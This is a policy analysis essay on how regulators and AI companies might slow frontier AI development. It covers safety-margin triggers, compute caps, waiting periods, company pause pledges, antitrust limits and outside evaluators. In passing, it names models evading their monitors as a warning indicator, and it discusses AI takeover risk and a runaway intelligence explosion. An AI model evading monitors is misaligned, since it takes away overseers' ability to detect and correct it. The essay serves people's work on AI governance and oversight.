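The simulations should also include conflicting signals. Some fisheries use a "traffic light" system with several indicators, and the California guide warns that managers must decide beforehand what to do when one is red and another is green. An AI regulator would face this conflict if loss stayed well above its limit while models began to evade their monitors. Slowing down whenever any indicator turned red would miss fewer dangers but cause more false alarms.

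### When an approaching trigger speeds things up

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts stock trading when prices move too far in a day. If the main index of 300 shares rose or fell by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timings in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5 percent limit at 1:12 in the afternoon. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had fallen 7 percent. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 in the morning and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

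One explanation is the "magnet effect". Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it comes, and their sales push the price towards the trigger. Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second data on futures contracts. As the index approached a limit, neither volatility nor the probability of a further price fall changed much, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. The distance to the limit had no such effect in a comparison period without the breaker. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the limit, while supply did not.

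Other studies disagree about how strong the effect is. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find in a theoretical model that volatility rises drastically near the trigger, and their data support the model. They also find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the Chinese breakers failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the two thresholds, where the fall looked most dramatic.

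That week, a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was also about to expire, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute. Some observers also thought the thresholds were too low, since they would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. Before choosing a trigger, any AI regulator could use past data to check how often it would have been reached. Overall, the evidence makes a magnet effect likely but doesn't show that it caused the crash.

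An AI company that expects a slowdown has a similar reason to bring forward its most valuable training run. Mehta warns that companies might race to cross a milestone before stricter rules apply, or conceal their progress. The temptation could be stronger for a company than for a trader, because the Chinese halts lasted minutes or hours, while a slowdown could last months. If one trigger covers the whole industry, a company that holds back gives up its own run but barely delays the slowdown.

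The comparison fails on speed and the number of participants, because investors can sell in seconds, while a frontier training run needs chips, data and months of preparation, and only a few companies can attempt one. A regulator could require notice of each large run and count its expected result against the margin from the day it starts. Without such notice, a rush to train AI models could be harder to spot than the Chinese rush to sell. Every sale moved a public index at once, but a training run changes the measured loss only when evaluators test the model, so the margin could look healthy throughout the rush.

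A graded rule reduces the temptation to rush, because a company gains little by crossing the trigger a week earlier if the first step is small. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left almost no room between the warning and the closure. Mehta proposes escalating gradually and predictably, using recent averages, but the same scheme's immediate triggers for dangerous abilities could still prompt companies to rush.

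A company may also want to set off the trigger. Chen, Gao and colleagues found in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017) that large Chinese investors pushed individual shares up to their daily price limit and sold them at a profit the next day. A company that has just finished a strong model might similarly welcome an industry-wide stop that keeps its rivals behind. Separate triggers for each company would remove that advantage but let a rival overtake the company that slowed down.

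### When to lift the slowdown

If the same margin started and ended a slowdown, small random measurement errors would decide each result whenever the margin was close to that point. With measurements every two months, the regulator would then start or end a slowdown about three times a year. The release point should therefore be higher than the trigger point. To allow at least six months of full-speed work before the next slowdown, the regulator would need a margin of 0.129, which is the 0.051 for reaction time plus 0.078 for the six months. Safety work would have to produce this margin by making it safe to reach a lower loss.

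New Zealand's fisheries standard sets its trigger and release points at different stock levels and requires more confidence for release. The government considers closing a fishery once the stock is more likely than not below the hard limit, normally 10 percent of its unfished size. It will not reopen the fishery until someone shows at least a 70 percent probability that the stock has recovered to the soft limit, normally 20 percent. According to the standard, requiring the higher probability prevents a fishery from reopening and soon having to close again.

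These numbers also shift the burden of proof. Closing the fishery requires evidence that the stock is probably in trouble, and reopening it requires evidence that the stock has recovered. The same shift makes sense for AI. A regulator who had to prove danger to start a slowdown and again to keep it in place would usually fail the second time, because the company has most of the data.

Meta's safety framework states a release condition of this kind in words. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and no other barrier stands in the way, the company will not develop it further "until such a time as adequate mitigations have been identified". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the framework 50 percent for its policy on halting development, crediting its clear commitment but asking for more detail on how development would stop. However, the quoted wording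 only requires Meta to identify mitigations, and it sets no threshold for "adequate" like New Zealand's 70 percent. A usable condition would require the mitigation to pass a stated test on the model itself.

Proving that a safety margin has recovered can require some of the activity that the slowdown forbids. The New Zealand standard notes that scientists will probably need to fish in a closed fishery to show that the stock has recovered. AI researchers may also need to build a slightly stronger model, under tight restrictions, to find out whether a new monitor works on it. A pause that banned all such work would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it.

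Growing computing power complicates the restart. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company has four times as much after a one-year pause. If it devotes the same share to capability research, that research goes twice as fast, and the company needs twice the margin under the reaction-time formula, or 0.103. To resume at its old pace, it would have to use an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. A release order should therefore specify the speed at which development may resume.

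Gan also shows how a slowdown can end too soon because time has run out. The lead over a rival allows 12 months of delay. But if the company moves its capability research into safety during the pause and then returns to its usual 5 percent for safety, it would need to pause for 17.2 months to stay under the cap on danger afterwards. A regulator would have to either miss the deadline or let the company resume before it was ready. One plan that works in the model puts all computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then keeps 40 percent there while development resumes. This assumes safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate.

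A slowdown can also fail by never ending. The New Zealand guidelines mention the cod of the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, which had not recovered despite closures and heavy cuts in catches, though the cuts may have been too small. An AI slowdown that ends only after a scientific discovery could last just as long, since nobody can promise the discovery. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, a year-long pause beginning after about month 12.8 of the scenario raises the total risk, because people keep using a dangerous model during the pause.

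New Zealand limits this problem with a timetable. Scientists estimate how long a depleted stock would take to reach its target with no fishing, and the recovery plan may take at most twice that long. An AI regulator could estimate how long safety research would take to meet the release condition with all available computing power, and schedule a review at twice that time. Mehta proposes a broader limit, under which the legislature would have to renew the regulator's powers periodically. But if the powers lapsed when legislators failed to agree, deadlock could end a slowdown that the evidence still supported. A safer law would keep the slowdown in force for a short, fixed period while legislators voted on it.

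## Choosing what to slow and estimating the delay

When the safety margin reaches the trigger, a regulator could restrict the size of new models, the research that goes into them or what companies may do with finished ones. The choice matters a great deal. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, one proposed measure would delay dangerous AI by about a year and another by two or three days. The main options are:

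| Throttle | What it restricts | What continues | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | The size of each training run | Small experiments, smaller runs, all use of models | Better algorithms, and more computing power per answer |
| AI research compute cap | The share of computing power that goes into making models more capable | Serving customers, safety research | Capability work under another label or at another company |
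| Waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research | Training, testing, research with older models | The older models are nearly as good |
| Delayed training run | The start of one run | All other research | The run starts later but with better algorithms |
| Blocked deployment | Release to customers, use inside the company, or both | Training, and research with permitted models | A ban on release alone leaves the company free to use the model itself |

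### Why limits on training compute leak

A limit on training compute forbids any run above a set number of operations, say 10^26, but researchers can still use small experiments to find more efficient algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, three years after the limit took effect, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^24 by then. If algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, the limit would have to fall nine- to 27-fold in a single year.

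Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would fit under such a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in December, at about the time Kaplan published its loss curves. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many of these models used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, the Mythos and Fable lines, to have used more. A limit of 10^26 might therefore have stopped only Anthropic's best models.

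A limit on training compute would slow progress more if better algorithms themselves depended on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Under a fixed limit, those benefits would have stopped growing. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that other improvements help at every scale it tested. Together they had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much computing power, even in small models.

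Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the computation used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than training GPT-2, a model from 2019. The experiments for the original transformer took only 4 × 10^19 operations.

This count probably makes caps look weaker than they are. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at large scale, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. The computing power needed for the more demanding innovations is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have done little in the past might slow algorithmic progress by 2028. On the other hand, researchers short of computing power would design experiments that use less of it. Barnett's caps also apply to all the experiments behind an innovation, so a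 limit on single training runs would restrict much less.

A company can also get more from a model that complies with the limit by using more computing power for each answer. Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb for this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ord (2025) counts in factors of ten:

effective factors of ten = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in use

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. The extra computing power adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, to the exponent.

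This setting uses so much computing power that a company with enough chips to run a million copies of the model could run only 100 this way. Many methods for using extra computing power also stop helping at some point. The company would save the setting for a few hard and valuable problems, but unfortunately AI research has many of those. The company could also train its next model on the best answers produced this way, so that the new model gives similar ones with less computing power. Ord compares this to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which searched thousands of positions to find good moves and then learned to find them with less searching.

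### Moving computing power out of capability research

A cap on AI research computing power would in principle address both leaks, because it also counts small experiments and AI agents that do research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would move computing power out of capability research only after the audit.

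A company would record who ran each job on its chips, the kind of chip used, the number of hours and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since a new chip does as much work in an hour as an old one does in several. People and AI models would then sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks.

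Their example shows a hypothetical company before and after the shift:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2 percent appears to be customer traffic that the company later uses to train its models. The cap takes 45 points from capability research and gives 32 of them to customers. Those chips keep earning money, so the cap is far easier for a company to accept than a pause. Safety and other non-capability research gets only seven points, though this nearly triples its share. If the slowdown has to restore a safety margin, the split looks too generous to customers.

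Gan analyses the related question of whether extra safety research should take its computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also exposes people to the dangers of each stage for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. If those models would improve services greatly, it is better to take chips from customers now. If the improvement would be modest, some should come from capability research too.

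In the example, research keeps 30 percent of its former computing power. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times as much computing power makes an AI company's research about 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, the company's research would slow to slightly more than half its former speed, rather than to 30 percent.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by one year. The intelligence explosion is the phase in which AI models that do AI research make progress accelerate sharply. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of computing power from 64 percent to 15 leaves it with less than a quarter of what it had. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, research gets back to its old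 amount in 12.6 months. If the total grows by 180 percent a year, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's assumption, this takes about 17 months. Research would then run roughly that far behind, minus the benefit of the algorithms it had already found.

A cap on the *share* of computing power therefore postpones the growth of capability research without ending it. To keep the amount used for that research constant, a regulator would have to halve the percentage every time the company's total doubled. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system.

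The easiest way around the cap is to call capability research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work, because missing real capability work does more harm than counting harmless work by mistake. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because the company could then do nothing useful for safety with the rest of its chips. Because doubtful cases count, some safety research, such as work on making models follow instructions more reliably, may still use up part of the cap.

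Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to their computing power. If a company hid capability work in a tenth of this research, the sample would include at least one hidden project 96 percent of the time. But a competent engineer can describe almost any training experiment as a safety study, so the auditor would need the code as well as the description.

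Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error around 6 percent even if the company tries to cheat. If this means 6 percentage points of total computing power, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. The auditor's records also don't include research that a partner does on the partner's own chips, so Dean and Larsen would have the company state that it has no such arrangement.

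The minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August avoid the argument over labels. Customers would get at least 70 percent of a company's computing power and published safety research at least 25 percent, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have a good reason not to seek capability breakthroughs in the published research, because their rivals could use the results. But if a company did make one, it would be available to everyone, including developers the rule doesn't cover.

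Some designs tighten more gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on research computing power with a progressive tax below it, and adds a limit on single training runs in case companies evade the other two. The tax would address harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses too rapid for people to adapt to, while the cap would guard against sudden harms. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers incentives that would take effect once automated AI research passes a preset danger level, giving companies reason to shift chips and staff to safety or to deploying existing AI more widely.

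### Waiting periods and blocked deployment

Under a waiting period, a company can finish a new model, test it and perhaps sell it, but cannot yet use it to improve later models. Amodei proposed an initial 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months.

A rule like this needs a precise starting point, because companies save many versions of a model while they train it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) would start the delay when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version. For the next 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety tests, though it could keep training. In an emergency, the auditor could lift the restriction early for one named version,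 for instance to stop a harmful model that was already loose.

Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which creates a loophole. A company could improve its model by 3 percent a week and argue that no single step was significant. annawang closes the loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. After five weeks of 3 percent improvements, the new model would be 16 percent better than the earlier one, and the company could no longer call the change small.

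The more serious limitation is that research continues with the previous model. The wait therefore has little effect at first, but a large one during an intelligence explosion. If better models double the speed of research every six months, a company restricted to models two months old works at 79 percent of the speed it could reach with its newest ones. If the speed doubles every month, it works at 25 percent. A 60-day wait also limits a company to at most six rounds a year of models improving their successors, however fast the models become.

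Blocking deployment can mean banning a model's commercial release or banning its use inside the company. If a regulator blocks only the commercial release, the company can still use the model for its own research, along with the chips that would have served customers, which could even speed up development. A ban on internal use works like a waiting period with no set end date. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls one version of this ban a freeze, in which nobody may use a model above a chosen level of ability for AI research.

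They find the cap about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research from the first day, while the lag has a larger effect later. They say they may well change their minds, but their judgment fits the arithmetic above.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, would combine the two. Both restrictions would begin on 1 April 2027 for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The bill doesn't yet state the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but point out several gaps.

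The worst is an exemption for models trained with no more than 10^25 operations. If a new exempt model is better than the older, larger models that the wait allows, a company will use the exempt one. With algorithms improving nine- to 27-fold a year, a new 10^25 model would match a 10^26 model that was 8 to 13 months old. The exemption would therefore most weaken long waits, which would otherwise slow research the most. Companies might also escape the cap by doing their research with exempt models.

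Start-ups could use a big company's newest model for AI research without waiting and without adding to that company's total, and the results might reach that company. Each company could also choose the method of counting its operations, and the assignment of chips to tasks, that made its research share look smallest.

### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

The AI Futures Project estimates these delays with a model of how AI progress speeds up AI research. People, AI models and computing power for experiments produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute produce more capable AI models, which then do more of the research. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows this cycle. The forecasters enter a range for each uncertain quantity, run the forecasting model many times with and without a restriction, and report the median delay.

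Lifland published most of the results below on 1 December. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model a day later to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Their figures serve as a check on the calculation but are not independent evidence.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
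| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

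The delay grows from one milestone to the next because progress speeds up in between, so an AI model of a given age is further behind the newest one. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halted during each wait. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, which he considered pitifully short. The forecasting model's estimate of a 37-day delay in reaching superintelligence is less than half of that, mainly because research doesn't halt in the model.

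Postponing one training run by six weeks achieves even less. Anthropic keeps doing research in the meantime, so the run starts with six more weeks of knowledge. In the model, about 95 percent of the delay disappears, leaving 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but it would have to be off by a factor of ten to reach even three weeks. The company may still benefit in a way the model doesn't measure, because it can use the six weeks to improve its security before there is a stronger AI model to steal.

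The results for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. No law could be in force by then, and a rule that covered only large advances would have less effect. The starting date matters because the first milestone may come soon. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by May 2027, a month after SB 27's restrictions would begin.

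A larger uncertainty is how AI gets better at research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates improving a measured score from improving what the score is meant to measure. In the AI Futures Project's version, AI gets better at both kinds of research equally fast. If judging real value improves only a sixth as fast, because feedback on it is slow and hard to measure, the date for automating nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is larger than the delay from any throttle in the table. The assumption would also change the throttles' effects, because when progress is slower, a two-month-old model is closer to the newest one and a waiting period reduces research by less.

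*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that algorithms improve only as fast as computing power for experiments allows. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. The paper rules out by assumption an explosion driven by better software alone, which is what the AI Futures Project fears. If the paper's view is right, limits on computing power would work much better than Barnett's count of innovations suggests, and governments would have more time to introduce them.

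None of these models includes accidents. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might lose little speed if it avoided such setbacks. A throttle would then burden companies less, but it would also delay AI development less than the models predict. Nobody has tested whether slower companies have fewer accidents.

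### Whether a slowdown stores up a later jump

A company that can't use its chips or ideas today may use them all at once later. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for a limit on training compute to lead to rapid progress later. First, the limit must end suddenly or someone must evade it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up most of the way to where they would have been without it.

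A limit on training compute comes closest to meeting both. Suppose the limit stays at 10^26 operations for two years while companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and their computing power doubles every six months. On the day the limit ends, they could start a training run 16 times as large, twice the gain that Forethought compares to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The new model would still take months to train, which would give some warning. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models.

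An AI research compute cap stores up less. When it ends, Larsen and Dean's example company can raise its research share from 19 percent back to 64 percent, and research speeds up at once. But the company still has to make the discoveries it missed during the slowdown. A waiting period stores up only the models that haven't finished waiting, at most 60 to 90 days' worth. This is one reason annawang would let training continue during the wait. If the rule also blocked the next round of training, better algorithms would pile up unused, and companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

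A ban on commercial release creates a different kind of jump. The company sees each advance as it happens, but customers, and the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, face several advances at once when the ban ends. A regulator could make the jump smaller by letting defenders use the blocked models early.

Catching up also affects when to slow down. If companies make up six months of a year's pause, dangerous models arrive six months late, but companies pass through the last stages faster than they would have without the pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against full pauses for this reason, because time is most valuable when people have models strong enough to learn about the danger from. Its adjustable caps would save most of the slowing for that stage. This works only if a regulator can recognise the stage when it arrives, which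 the measurement problems make doubtful.

The longer a slowdown lasts, the more dangerous it is if somebody breaks it. By then the world may have far more chips and much better algorithms, and the models could be close to doing AI research alone. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a developer who broke an agreement at that point might complete an intelligence explosion within days, before anyone could respond. A waiting period alone wouldn't reduce the stock of chips, and under Larsen and Dean's plan that stock would keep growing to serve customers.

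## Who decides, and who can enforce the decision

Someone has to order a slowdown and make companies obey. That could be the company itself, a group of companies under an agreement, outside assessors, or a government. A company can see everything it does but has the strongest commercial reasons to continue. A government can punish companies that disobey, but it depends on others for information, and most of the powers it would need are still proposals.

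### What companies promised about pausing

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In version 2.2 (May 2025), the company promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. A Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model, and staff could report breaches anonymously.

Under the policy, Anthropic also "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. The promise was therefore weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when a company is also most tempted to break it.

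Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Mehta, it replaced the pause commitments with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Outsiders can learn from these documents what the company plans to do and how dangerous it thinks its models are, but they can no longer cite the old promise to pause.

The clause about rivals already contained the usual argument against promising to stop alone. In the November essay, Amodei gives the company's wider reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and building it safely is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nobody outside the company can tell when this promise takes effect, because it depends on whether the company's leaders have changed their minds.

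Karpf (2026) predicted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic would revise its proposals for slowing down "if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Karpf was writing about the September essay, but the February rewrite fits the description. Mehta concludes from the rewrite that AI companies need a plan made in advance for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, equivalent to a bank's "living will".

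Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company leads its rivals to raise their safety standards. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed. The mechanism should also work in reverse, because a leader that drops its promise to pause gives its rivals a reason to drop theirs.

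OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of a different kind, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what "close" means, so OpenAI could hardly break the promise.

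### How twelve companies' policies score on halting

The most systematic comparison of these promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI. Its researchers scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

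One criterion asks whether a company has a clear policy to halt development when it can't achieve the required safeguards. Nobody scored above 50 percent:

| Company | Score | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Halts further development at critical capability levels | Doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 50% | Pauses training of more capable models | Vaguer about models it has deployed |
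| Meta | 50% | Stops development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
| xAI | 50% | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Applies only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| The other eight | 25% or less | Mostly unclear or not binding | |

The score for xAI looks generous, since saying that it "may" shut a system down doesn't commit the company to doing so. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced. That leaves OpenAI and Meta with the firmest promises in the group, though both are incomplete.

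OpenAI's policy sets an unusually concrete threshold for AI self-improvement. The company crosses it when AI produces a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to act, which would use up a great deal of the safety margin.

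The study also examined who inside a company can overrule its managers. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. A board committee oversees those leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. Most companies have nothing comparable. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

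SaferAI graded companies' written policies, which may not match what the companies do. xAI's draft policy included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final policy without them. The draft wasn't binding, but a threshold is of little use if a company can remove it after crossing it. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model's test results, though it had promised to share them.

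California has made such promises partly enforceable. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, including how they handle models they use only internally. A company that violates its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a single violation. A company with a research budget of $1 billion a year spends $1 million in under nine hours. A worse problem is that the law doesn't require companies to promise to pause, so a company can avoid the fine by removing that promise from its policy.

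### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next pretraining run until January to give itself time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic's delay is real evidence that a leading company will hold back its largest training run without an order or an agreement with its rivals, but weak evidence that companies can regulate themselves. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and it alone will judge whether security and alignment have improved enough. No outsider could have stopped the company from starting the run a week into the delay. The delay also sacrificed little progress, since forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

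A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among companies to slow down might break it.

### Agreements between companies

Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, as Felstead describes it, has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
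3. Other developers receive a warning and also stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ in what makes the other companies pause:

| Version | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little |
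| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's own contract with a shared auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | The law | None |

AI companies that agree to pause together risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally judge an agreement by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against the harm. They treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without this weighing, because they almost always do harm. Agreements among competitors to restrict output usually belong to that group, and a joint pause restricts output by design. The common limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed would face the same problem if companies adopted them by contract.

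A shared auditor would help the companies' antitrust defense a little. One company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work, but the companies could argue that courts should apply the rule of reason because the auditor is independent and its tests are objective. Felstead compares this with cases in which a product can't exist unless competitors cooperate, such as a sports league that can't sell matches unless its teams agree on the rules. That comparison seems weak for AI, because companies can build models without agreeing to pause.

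Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust specialist who said that an earlier Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably stops courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. Companies would then have to show that a pause was good for competition, which is much harder than showing that it was prudent.

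*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an agreement to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

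The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as an agreement, and publicly supporting an essay falls short of signing a contract. But the case shows why a government promise of leniency might not be enough, since private customers can sue too.

Amodei had asked the government to mediate between companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than a waiver for conversations. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt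 such powerful companies.

Most of the specialists the Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed a formal exemption. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But many would welcome official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

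That is probably true of sharing test methods or reporting incidents. A binding joint slowdown is harder to fit into existing law, and a coordinated pause avoids antitrust risk only if a government orders it.

### Outside assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Under Amodei's September proposal, embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

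The evaluators could see more than any regulator does now, including a training run in progress, but they could not order a company to do anything. If an evaluator found that the safety margin had shrunk to the level meant to trigger a slowdown, the company could ignore the finding and continue.

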